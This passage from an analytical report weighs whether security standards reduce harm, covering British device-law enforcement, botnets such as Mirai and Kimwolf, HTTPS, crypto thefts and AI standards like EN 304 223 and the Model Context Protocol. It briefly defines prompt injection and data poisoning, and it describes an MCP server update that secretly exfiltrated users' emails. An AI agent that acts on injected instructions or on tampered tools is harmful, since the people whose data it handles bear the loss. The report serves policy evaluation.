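The gap probably reflects how FATF applies pressure. It can't fine anybody, but it can put a country on its "grey list" of places with weak controls, and economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A finance ministry that fears listing can pass a law fairly quickly and show it to the assessors. Inspecting exchanges takes trained staff and several years, and the thefts and scams it might help solve often have victims in other countries. FATF also judges whether laws work in practice, so the pressure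 to enforce may grow.

### The British device law since April 2024

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the British rules on passwords, flaw reports and update periods. Its *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024) lists its powers.

| Power | What it does | When OPSS expects to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance notice | Orders a business to meet its duty by a set date | Advice is not enough or has failed |
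| Stop notice | Bars supply until the business takes set steps | The product could cause harm and the business isn't acting in time |
| Recall notice | Orders a business to get products back from customers | Other notices or seizure would not be enough |
| Monetary penalty | Fines a business, with a possible daily addition | To remove the profit from a breach or deter others |

OPSS can also ask a court to order products forfeited and can prosecute a business that ignores a notice. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. A business normally has 10 days to object before a notice takes effect and can appeal to a tribunal afterwards.

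OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26* records more than 100 product assessments and checks of more than 200 makers' disclosure policies. Staff bought products such as smart locks, thermostats, plugs and children's devices to see whether they complied. That is a sizeable sample for one year, judging by DSIT's count of the products and brands on sale in Britain. OPSS also advised businesses and ran a campaign for shoppers. OPSS describes the result as a clearer baseline of compliance across the market but does not say how many products or policies failed.

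As far as the public record shows, no formal action followed. OPSS's list of enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 has entries for cables, doors, toys and foaming soap, but none under the device law. The two lists covering April 2024 to March 2025 have none either. The delivery report, which also covers April to September 2025, mentions no notice or fine under the law in that period. OPSS adds to its lists periodically, so a late entry is possible.

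These lists are good evidence about notices and fines but poor about lighter measures. Under its enforcement policy, OPSS (2026) routinely publishes notices, penalties, cautions and convictions, but not cases it settles with advice alone. It may therefore have written to dozens of makers who don't appear in the lists, and some of those letters may have brought makers into compliance.

DSIT's survey found that retailers were applying pressure before OPSS could. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *What is the PSTI Act and what are its implications?* said some clients learned of the Act only when John Lewis and other large companies raised it with them. A shop that refuses to stock a product can hurt its maker more quickly than a regulator can. But refusal has little effect on a seller who lists products on an online marketplace under an untraceable name.

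### Testing the case for advice before penalties

When the law took effect, the government promised in *Regulations*, its guidance for businesses, that enforcement would be "pragmatic and proportionate" and would take account of how new the law was. Under OPSS's enforcement policy, advice alone is more likely to be enough when the risk is fairly low, the business has a good record or has acted in good faith, someone else caused the breach, or the business has committed to fixing it. The argument for advice over fines has some merit, because many makers misunderstood the rules and a fine for a missing web page might teach them little that a letter would not.

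OPSS has acted on similar failures under other laws. In August 2024 it served compliance notices on a stove maker that had not produced its technical documents. The maker did not respond, and two months later OPSS barred it from putting ten models on the market. OPSS also made unannounced inspections of 28 makers of toughened glass and found that none could at first produce a compliant declaration of performance. It served nine notices prohibiting supply and warned 25 makers about their future conduct. By March 2026, when OPSS published its report, the makers had completed 88% of the required actions. Paperwork was a large part of both cases, as it is under the device law, so OPSS does not regard missing documents as too trivial for formal action.

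However, the stove and glass rules dated from 2010 and 2013, so these cases are consistent with OPSS being more patient with a new law. The security rules for home car chargers, which took effect at the end of 2022, are a closer comparison. Wallbox's Copper SB charger did not meet them, and OPSS secured an undertaking that required the company to stop selling it in Britain by the end of June 2024, about 18 months after the rules took effect. By the end of March 2026, the device law had been in force for 23 months without a published case. OPSS may have moved faster on chargers because they draw heavy loads from the power grid.

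Risk may explain more than the age of the law does. OPSS gives priority to products that could injure people, and in May 2025 it declared a national incident over 103,000 tumble dryers that could catch fire. A camera with a weak password looks minor by comparison because it is unlikely to hurt its owner. But a botnet uses thousands of devices together to harm strangers. A regulator that assesses one product at a time will tend to keep ranking such devices low, even as the law ages.

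Disclosure policies became much more common around the time the law took effect, without any published penalties, which supports giving advice first. But fewer than one in ten of the makers that still lacked a policy adopted one in the following year. Advice seems to have worked on makers that were willing to comply, and the rest may need something stronger. Similarly, in the Dutch quarantine experiment, emailing customers with infected devices had no measurable effect, but cutting off their internet access did.

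Browser makers and card networks also warned before they punished, but they usually said when the punishment would start. Symantec received years of warnings and then a published timetable, and Visa told merchants when fines would begin. OPSS has not announced when its period of advice will end. It now has a baseline, so it could check the same makers again and publish how many had improved, as it did for glass.

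The government is conducting an interim review of the law, and officials met manufacturers, importers and retailers in August 2026. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026), the invitation to the meeting, lists as topics businesses' dealings with government and OPSS while the law was being developed, the cost of complying, the effects on businesses and consumers, and how Britain should respond to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. It does not list enforcement since 2024 as a separate topic. From December 2027 most makers that also sell in the EU will face fines there of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. The prospect of these fines may improve devices sold in Britain, whatever OPSS does.

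## Incident data: did standards reduce harm?

Publication, uptake and enforcement matter only if they reduce attacks and thefts. To show that they do, a researcher has to compare products or places with and without a rule, before and after it took effect. Suppose infected devices in one country fall from 10 per 10,000 connections to 6 after it passes a password law, while in a neighbouring country without one they fall from 10 to 8. The best estimate of the law's effect is the difference between the two falls, 2 per 10,000 rather than 4. This method, called difference in differences, works only if infections would have fallen by the same amount in both countries without the law.

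Leaving out the second country can be badly misleading. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that Mirai shrank from about 600,000 devices at the end of November 2016 to about 100,000 three months later. No country's password law explains that fall. Deutsche Telekom had patched its customers' routers, and a few other network operators had probably acted too. A government that had passed a password law in December 2016 could still have taken credit for the fall of more than 80%.

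### Why incident data are scarce

Most victims of insecure devices don't report anything. The owner of a hijacked camera rarely notices, and a company whose website goes down may not know which devices attacked it, or may not want to publicise the attack.

Devices also stay in use for years. The British device law had been in force for two years and seven months by December 2026. If owners replace a tenth of their devices each year, only about a quarter of the devices now in British homes were sold under the law. If all devices were equally at risk, the law could have cut infections by only about a quarter, even if it had stopped every infection in the devices sold under it.

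Attacks also cross borders. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of Mirai infections at the time of its first famous attack, and half the targets were in the United States. The size of attacks on British websites is therefore weak evidence of the British law's effect. The number of infected devices in Britain would be a better measure, but infections are hard to count because home internet addresses change often, so one device can appear under many. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai's scans coming from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, though the botnet peaked at about 600,000 devices.

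### How Mirai spread

Each device infected with Mirai contacted random internet addresses, looking for machines that accepted Telnet, an old remote login protocol. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs picked at random from a list of 62. If a pair worked, the device sent the address and login to the attacker's server, and another program logged in and installed the malware.

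This simple method infected about 65,000 devices in 20 hours. The botnet then settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, enough to send 623 gigabits of traffic per second at the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs in September 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues tracked its growth by finding the distinctive pattern of Mirai's scans in the traffic reaching 4.7 million unused addresses.

A rule against shared factory passwords would have blocked most of this early growth, but not the peak. On 26 November 2016, less than four months after Mirai appeared, a variant began exploiting a software flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage customers' routers, so it did not need to guess a password. Antonakakis and colleagues called random default passwords "a first step" and predicted that attackers would turn to software flaws.

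Governments had a practical reason to start with passwords. Bellman and van Oorschot (2020), in *Best Practices for IoT Security*, examined 1,014 pieces of device security advice and classed 91% as desired outcomes instead of actions someone could carry out. A ban on default passwords also describes an outcome, but it makes fairly clear what a manufacturer must do. Advice to "validate input data" doesn't make that clear, though it bears more directly on software flaws. Rules that are easy to write and check won't necessarily cover the most damaging attacks.

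### What the largest botnets of 2025 and 2026 exploited

Aisuru, the botnet behind many of the record attacks of 2025, spread mainly through software flaws that were already publicly known. *The Most Powerful Ever?* (2025), a report by the Chinese security company XLab, lists 14 flaws in cameras, routers and video recorders, three of them dating from 2013. In April 2025 the operators also broke into the server that supplied updates for Totolink routers. Owners who followed the usual advice to keep their routers updated could then install the malware without knowing it, and the botnet soon passed 100,000 devices.

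Kimwolf, a related botnet, grew even larger by getting inside home networks. Krebs on Security (2026) describes how it worked:

1. Some companies sell access to other people's home internet connections, which customers use to disguise where their traffic comes from. The connection often runs through a phone app or a television box whose owner is unaware of it.
2. An attacker rented such a connection and asked it to open a website name that pointed to an address inside the home network. The companies blocked requests for these addresses, but not for names that led to them.
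3. From there, the attacker looked for devices running Android Debug Bridge, a factory testing tool that accepts commands without a login, and used it to install the malware.

A home router normally blocks requests from outside, but these came from inside the home network. Benjamin Brundage, the founder of the security company Synthient, bought several of the television boxes most common in the botnet and found the testing tool switched on in nearly all of them. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* puts the number of infected devices at more than 2 million.

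| Botnet | Main way in | Estimated devices | Would unique passwords have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016–17 | Factory passwords, then a router flaw | 600,000 at its peak | Mostly, until the router flaw |
| Aisuru, 2024–26 | Known software flaws and a hijacked update server | 300,000 to 4 million | Mostly not |
| Kimwolf, 2025–26 | A testing tool with no login | About 2 million | No |

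These counts are uncertain, as the estimates for Aisuru show. XLab gave 300,000, Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* gave about 500,000, and a quarterly report from Cloudflare (2025) gave 1 to 4 million. The quarterly report also recorded an attack of 29.7 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the size of the one on Krebs. Faster home connections probably account for part of that growth. The average connection speed of hijacked devices in North America rose by 75% in the year to mid-2025, according to Nokia Deepfield (2026), which monitors attacks for network operators.

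Kimwolf got into devices without using a password, so the British password rule did not cover it. The full European standard, EN 303 645, would have, because it requires manufacturers to disable network interfaces that a product doesn't need. Britain left that requirement out of its law. No such rule would help with some television boxes, which already contain malware when sold. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the botnet Badbox 2.0 relies on these boxes.

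The other two British duties are more relevant to the problem. Aisuru's operators used an unpatched flaw in a Cambium Networks router for more than a year. According to XLab's *Botnets Never Die*, XLab had reported the flaw to Cambium and received no response. A working disclosure policy might have helped, though the British law would not have obliged Cambium to fix the flaw.

Some botnets still spread by guessing passwords. XLab found an Aisuru variant that spread through weak passwords as well as software flaws, and Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026) argues that most of Mirai's descendants still rely on default or common logins. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed machines, found 117,000 login pages for one type of home router. An attacker could try passwords on any of them, but the scan doesn't show how many still accepted the factory password. Censys and XLab could both be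 right if many small botnets guess passwords while the largest use other methods.

### The takedown of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. Together the four had hijacked more than 3 million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The following months show how much a before-and-after comparison depends on the dates chosen.

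Cloudflare, which protects about a fifth of websites, blocked 130 attacks larger than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third (Cloudflare, 2026). Cloudflare suggested that the takedown might have caused the third-quarter drop. That is possible, but the delay would need explaining, because the first two quarters alone would suggest that the takedown had failed or even made things worse.

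The number of devices available to attackers didn't fall. Nokia (2026) says Kimwolf is no longer active but has split into more than 20 competing botnets. Nokia Deepfield (2026) counted 8 million devices taking part in attacks on a typical day, up from 1 million a year earlier. In Censys's data, only 9% of Aisuru's known control servers remained active after the takedown, but within four months the total had more than doubled from its earlier level. Those figures come from a public list to which anyone can contribute, so part of the increase may be due to better reporting.

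After authorities and companies shut down Kimwolf's control servers in December 2025, its developers began storing server addresses on the Ethereum blockchain to prepare for further takedowns, according to Unit 42 (2026), a security company's research team. Blockchain records are hard to remove, unlike ordinary website names, which a domain registrar can cancel.

### How to test a device security law

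The surveys, product checks and enforcement reports on the British law don't estimate its effect on attacks, and neither do these botnet studies. Van Harten and colleagues found no shared passwords on six popular devices, but they had no earlier devices to compare them with and bought all six in the Netherlands, where the British law doesn't apply.

Researchers could compare infected devices per connection in Britain and in similar countries without a password law, before and after April 2024. The main difficulty is that manufacturers often sell the same product everywhere. If the British law also improves cameras sold in Ireland, the two countries will look alike even though the law worked. A few manufacturers told DSIT they would sell non-compliant products abroad. Researchers could test the law's effect more directly by buying the same model from these manufacturers in Britain and abroad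 and trying to break into both.

Researchers could also compare methods of attack within Britain. A password law should reduce infections through passwords without directly affecting those through software flaws. But if attackers switch methods, this comparison will exaggerate the benefit. Suppose password infections fall from 5 per 10,000 connections to 1 while infections through flaws rise from 3 to 6. Password infections would fall by 80% but total infections by only an eighth, so a good study would report both figures.

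A regulator could get the strongest evidence by randomising its enforcement. Each year OPSS checks the policies of more makers than it takes formal action against. It could choose at random which non-compliant makers get a warning letter first, then test both groups' products a year later. The Dutch quarantine experiment used the same method on infected customers. The OPSS trial would measure the effect of enforcement on products, but probably not on attacks, because a few hundred makers are too few to change the size of a botnet.

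### What web encryption prevented

HTTPS is easier to assess because researchers can compare encrypted and unencrypted traffic on the same network at the same time. From 2012, for example, the American phone company Verizon added a tracking code to its customers' unencrypted web requests, which let advertisers recognise them. It could not add the code to HTTPS requests from the same phones. The FCC fined Verizon $1.35 million in 2016, but HTTPS had protected visitors to sites that used it before the FCC acted.

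In 2008 Charles Reis and colleagues measured how often web pages were altered before readers saw them, using a test page that they checked on arrival at about 50,000 addresses. About 1.3% received an altered copy. Most of the changes came from software on the visitor's computer, such as pop-up blockers, but some internet providers had inserted advertisements. HTTPS stops providers from altering pages, but it doesn't stop software that the user has installed from doing so.

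The same encryption stops some more serious attacks. In late 2010 a programmer released Firesheep, a browser add-on that let anyone on a café's open wireless network take over other customers' Facebook accounts. It worked because Facebook encrypted the login but not the pages that followed. Around the same time, somebody was inserting code into Facebook's login page in Tunisia to steal passwords, and Facebook responded by sending Tunisian users to the HTTPS version. Encryption blocked both attacks, but nobody knows how many accounts it protected.

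Encrypting one site doesn't protect it from weaknesses in others. In March 2015 an attack system in China altered scripts from the search company Baidu so that the browsers of people visiting other sites flooded GitHub with requests. GitHub already used HTTPS, but the attack relied on Baidu's failure to encrypt those scripts.

Encryption can also push an opponent to use a less selective method. When Wikipedia moved to HTTPS in 2015, governments could no longer block single articles, because network operators could see which site a person was visiting but not which page. Turkey, which had previously blocked individual articles, blocked all of Wikipedia from April 2017 to January 2020.

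### Phishing over HTTPS

HTTPS does not stop phishing, because fraudsters can get valid certificates too. The security company PhishLabs found HTTPS on fewer than 3% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2016, about 25% a year later and 49% a year after that. By the end of 2020 the share was 84%, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body.

These figures don't show that HTTPS caused more phishing. The rest of the web was also adopting encryption, and browsers had begun to label unencrypted pages, so fraudsters had the same reasons to switch as everyone else. The group's count of phishing sites did rise, from about 1.2 million in 2016 to nearly 5 million in 2023, but it depends partly on how many people report them.

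The more plausible harm is that people misread the browser's padlock symbol, which meant only that the connection was encrypted. Any fraudster could display it, but years of advice to look for the padlock had taught people to trust it. In a 2017 PhishLabs survey, more than 80% of respondents thought it meant a site was legitimate or safe. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood it correctly, and Chrome replaced it with a neutral icon in 2023.

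### Crypto thefts by year and cause

Thefts of crypto assets are unusually well documented because the payments are public. Chainalysis, which traces them, publishes annual totals. The table gives its early estimates for each year, some of which it later revised slightly.

| Year | Stolen | One of the year's largest thefts | How the thieves got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $3.3 billion | Poly Network, $610 million | A flaw in the code |
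| 2022 | $3.8 billion | Ronin, $620 million | Stolen keys |
| 2023 | $1.7 billion | Euler, $197 million | A flaw in the code |
| 2024 | $2.2 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $305 million | A deceived employee at a supplier |
| 2025 | $3.4 billion | Bybit, $1.5 billion | A hacked supplier |

The annual theft totals depend heavily on a few events. Without the Bybit theft, the 2025 total would be about $1.9 billion, lower than in 2024. The totals also rise and fall with asset prices and the amount people hold. The Poly Network and Euler attackers returned nearly everything, so the amount stolen can exceed the final loss.

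Decentralised finance (DeFi), meaning financial services that run on smart contracts, accounted for 82% of the money stolen in 2022. Not all of that money was stolen through flaws in code. The thieves who robbed Ronin, a link between two blockchains, obtained five of the nine keys used to approve withdrawals, and the contract worked as its developers had intended.

By 2024, stolen keys were the largest known cause of cryptocurrency theft. Chainalysis attributed 44% of the money stolen that year to them. Halborn, a company that reviews blockchain code, studied the 100 largest DeFi thefts and found that attacks that did not exploit the contracts themselves took about four-fifths of the money stolen in its sample in 2024. Its figure is higher partly because it left out thefts from ordinary exchanges and counted more kinds of attack than stolen keys.

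In the Bybit theft, the attackers got into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied Bybit's wallet software. They altered the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. Each transfer needed approval from several people. The page showed them a routine payment, but the instruction they signed handed over control of the wallet. Neither a token standard nor a review of the contract's code would have caught this.

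There is some evidence that contracts have become safer. Chainalysis noted in 2025 that the money deposited in DeFi services had recovered strongly since 2023 while thefts from them stayed comparatively low. Better code, wider use of reviews and faster responses to attacks could all have contributed. Thieves may also have found exchanges more profitable. The total amount stolen isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but losses from code flaws per dollar deposited would be more useful.

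### Audited and unaudited projects

Halborn, which sells code audits, reported that only about a fifth of the hacked projects in its study had been audited, and that these accounted for about a tenth of the losses. A project deciding whether to buy an audit needs to know how much one would lower its risk, and these figures don't show that.

Whether audited projects are hacked less often depends on how common audits are among all projects. If half of all projects have an audit but only a fifth of hacked ones do, audited projects are a quarter as likely to be hacked as unaudited ones. If a fifth of all projects have one, both groups are equally likely to be hacked. If only a tenth do, audited projects are more than twice as likely to be hacked.

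Even with that figure, the two groups would differ in other ways. Teams that pay for an audit may be more experienced and more careful with their keys, which would make audits look better than they are. They also tend to hold more money and so attract more capable thieves, which makes audits look worse. A fair comparison would match projects by age and by the amount they hold, and count only thefts through flaws in the code, since a code review isn't meant to protect keys. Assigning audits at random would be better still, and a fund with more applicants for free audits than places could easily do this.

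Individual cases show that audits don't guarantee security. Balancer, an exchange, had gone through 11 audits by four firms before thieves took about $128 million in November 2025 by exploiting how its contracts rounded numbers. Euler had also paid for several audits. Its flaw was in a function that developers had added after most of the reviews, and the reviewer who checked that function missed it. The norm of getting an audit before launch doesn't cover later changes.

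### When attackers change their method

When shops install chip readers, thieves can still use stolen card numbers online. American in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion between 2015 and 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, according to the Federal Reserve. Online shopping was growing anyway, so not all of the increase came from thieves switching away from in-person fraud.

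The same caution applies to botnets. Attackers were exploiting router flaws in 2016, years before any government banned default passwords, so the bans can't have caused the initial shift to exploits. Competition among botnet operators may have been a stronger reason. They were competing for the same devices, and Mirai removed other malware from each machine it infected. An operator with a new way in could reach devices that the others couldn't. Standards sometimes create new ways in, as ERC-777 did with its hooks.

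Closing one route is still worthwhile if the next one is harder for attackers to use. Running Mirai took little skill, and dozens of imitators used it after its author published the code. Aisuru's small group had a member whose job was to find and exploit flaws, according to XLab's anonymous source. The need for that skill should have kept out many of the amateurs who could run Mirai. But the operators of Aisuru and the other botnets sold access to the hijacked devices, so their customers could launch attacks without finding any flaws themselves.

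## AI safety standards so far, on the same four measures

Standards bodies have published standards for managing AI within an organisation and for protecting AI systems from attackers. They have also finished one of the standards the EU requested for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. No formal standard covers the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. For now, their developers rely on their own safety frameworks and a voluntary EU code.

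### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, about six years after they set up their AI committee. There is no obvious date from which to measure its time to publication, because a management-system standard doesn't address a single danger. The same text applies to a bank that buys a chatbot and to the company that trained it.

The European Commission did not think ISO/IEC 42001 was enough for the AI Act. Its *General FAQ* explains that the standard's goals and definitions don't match those of the quality management system the Act requires. The standard lets an organisation weigh risks against its own objectives, while the Act is mainly concerned with harm to other people's health, safety and rights. In May 2023 the Commission therefore asked CEN and CENELEC for new standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human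 oversight and cybersecurity.

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026. Neither deadline was realistic. The first allowed 23 months, but a requested standard that begins in Europe takes an average of 3.1 years to draft. The Commission set the second in June 2025, although Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, had reported in April that the work would probably finish in 2026.

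AI is also difficult to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point to random variation in AI systems' behaviour, their dependence on data, and immature evaluation methods. A water pipe either withstands a given pressure or bursts, but a system that screens job applications may treat one CV well and a nearly identical one badly, and experts still disagree about how many CVs a tester would need to try.

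CEN and CENELEC tried to save time in October 2025 by letting a draft skip its final vote if national members approved it at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. If a draft skips the vote, the drafters don't address comments from the enquiry until the next version, so the standard may be published with known faults. The first standard to be finished had a final vote anyway, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

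That standard is EN 18286, which specifies how a provider of high-risk AI should organise its quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it covers governance, documentation and control of a system throughout its life. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) says that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. EN 18286 was not late by the system's usual pace. It was adopted about three years and two months after the request, almost exactly the average for drafting, and cited three months later, compared with an average wait of 1.2 years in 2024.

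The others will take longer. The table combines the status Danish Standards reported in July with later information from DIN (2026), the German standards body, and an undated list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

| Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | German consultation closed on 11 November 2026 |
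| Cybersecurity | Danish consultation closed on 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | Danish consultation closed on 20 August 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | Consultation finished, with another vote to follow |
| Bias; data quality | Consultations expected to open in September 2026 |
| Transparency; human oversight | In development |

EN 18286 was cited about a year after its enquiry began. At that pace, the standards on bias and data quality would take legal effect in autumn 2027, two or three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Makers of wireless devices had six months between the citation of their security standards and the date the security rules applied.

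### The 2026 postponement

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU published the change on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline.

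The regulation lists two reasons that compliance had become more burdensome than expected: delayed standards, and member states' delays in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Finished standards alone would therefore not have been enough to keep the original date. But the Commission had already postponed its security rules for wireless devices by a year because the standards weren't ready, so companies could reasonably have expected the same for AI. Those that prepared early for August 2026 paid for the work sooner than competitors that waited.

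In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU, by amending it, "only bought (itself) more time". The delay helps companies if the standards arrive, because they can then follow a written specification instead of guessing what the law requires. But people such as job applicants and borrowers must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections.

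The same law also shows that a rule can arrive quickly without a standard. After an outcry in January 2026 over sexualised images of real people made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the outcry. It covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material because the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. Under the regulation, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. Someone will still have to decide what the state of the art is, and a standard could help.

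### Openness in drafting

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 she announced the result of an inquiry into who writes EU AI standards and how (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A non-governmental organisation had complained in July 2025 that private bodies were drafting texts with far-reaching legal effects and that the Commission had not done enough to keep the process open and accountable.

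In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent.

Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers, so the Commission sees far more of the drafting than the public does. The Ombudsman's suggestions don't bind CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. The suggestions also don't fit easily with the October 2025 shortcut, because the public has less influence over a standard if the drafters put off public comments until the next version.

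### The British AI code and its route through ETSI

As with connected devices, the British government wrote a code first and then took it to ETSI. It consulted on a draft in summer 2024 and published the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) on 31 January 2025. In April, ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a technical specification based on the code. The European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December, and ETSI (2026) announced it the next month.

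The standard has 13 principles for securing an AI system from design to retirement. It addresses threats including data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data, and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it reads. Researchers publicly demonstrated prompt injection in September 2022, which gives a starting date for comparison with Mirai.

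| Step | Connected devices | AI security |
|---|---|---|
| Danger becomes public | Mirai, September 2016 | Prompt injection, September 2022 |
| UK code of practice | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European standard | June 2020 | December 2025 |
| From code to European standard | 20 months | 11 months |
| From danger to European standard | 3 years 9 months | 3 years 3 months |

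ETSI took about half as long for AI security as it had for devices, but the British government was slightly slower, taking 28 months from the danger to its code instead of 25. The time from the danger to the standard was therefore only six months shorter for AI. Researchers had published data poisoning attacks by 2012, though, and counting from then, the AI standard took about 13 years.

It is unclear why ETSI was faster. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* describes the technical specification as the basis for the European standard, and British officials gathered comments through national bodies during the approval. ETSI had followed the same steps for devices, so familiarity may have helped. The AI standard may also have been easier to agree on because, like the device standard, it doesn't require anyone to adopt a competitor's technology.

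ETSI has published its AI cybersecurity standard, but the standard still lacks some of what the device standard eventually had. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the document on conformity assessment was still in development when the standard came out. No British law requires AI companies to follow any part of the standard. It is also separate from the cybersecurity standard that the Commission requested for the AI Act, so following it doesn't count as evidence of meeting the Act.

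### General-purpose models

The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The Commission points developers to the EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies, academics and civil society between September 2024 and July 2025. Those ten months were far less time than any of the formal standards for the Act has taken. But unlike a harmonised standard, the code doesn't give companies that follow it a presumption that they comply with the law.

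International committees have not filled the gap either. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* found in 2024 that standards bodies had focused on terminology and on AI in general, and had done little on the safety of the most capable models. Their work on risk management has since grown, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify which dangerous capabilities a developer should test for or which results should stop a release.

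### Certificates, signatures and safety frameworks

Few organisations seem to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The training company NovelVista cites industry estimates of about 350 organisations worldwide by mid-2026 and notes that ISO keeps no official count. ISO's annual survey for 2024, as summarised by the certification company GlobalSTD (2025), lists 96,709 certificates for the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 but doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001.

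That comparison is unfair because ISO/IEC 42001 is less than three years old. At the end of 2006, 14 months after publication, ISO/IEC 27001 had about 5,800 certificates, still far more than the estimated 350 for ISO/IEC 42001. But ISO/IEC 27001 had a head start, because many companies already held certificates under the British standard it replaced. The estimate for ISO/IEC 42001 could also be far from the true number, since nobody collects the figures centrally.

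ISO (2025) published the requirements for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 in July 2025, 19 months after the standard itself. By then, certifiers had already issued certificates to Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, among others. The European version of the standard is not due until January 2028, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*.

Most leading Western developers support the EU's code. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. The total of 26 is a poor measure of the safety chapter's uptake, because many signatories were small companies and the chapter applies only to makers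 of the most capable models.

Safety frameworks have spread as a norm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published theirs, according to METR, a group that evaluates AI models. As with a device maker's disclosure policy, someone still has to check whether the company follows its framework.

The best-known check of this kind concerns an earlier set of promises, which companies made to the White House in 2023. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those promises. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. For protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their security, so the low score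 for weights may reflect secrecy more than neglect. The overall average is harder to excuse, because several promises were about publishing information.

The timing of a safety report can also show that a company broke a promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental, but anyone who wanted to know about the model's dangers before using it still had to wait.

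A company can also change its own framework, whereas a formal standard's requirements stay fixed until its committee revises them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause is commercially understandable, but it makes OpenAI's safeguards depend on its least careful competitor.

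### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, has had the fastest uptake. It gives AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for their users, a common way to use outside tools such as email accounts and databases. Each program that offers tools to agents is called a server.

Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after the launch. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. A server can be a few lines of code that nobody uses, so the comparison exaggerates how much faster MCP spread. OpenAI's adoption of the protocol in March 2025 is better evidence that it had become a de facto standard, because OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic.

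The protocol's first version had no method for checking who was allowed to use a server, and the one Anthropic added in March 2025 was optional. It also depended on a registration step that many developers could not implement correctly. In one study, 96.6% of the tested servers that checked authorisation had a flaw in it. A new method replaced this step in November 2025, but the protocol keeps the old one as a fallback so that existing software still works. Web browsers likewise supported SSL for years after researchers had shown that it was unsafe.

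Other problems come from the servers themselves. The developer of an unofficial server for the email service Postmark released 15 ordinary versions, then added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. The protocol's official catalogue relies on its community for moderation and has postponed automatic code scanning.

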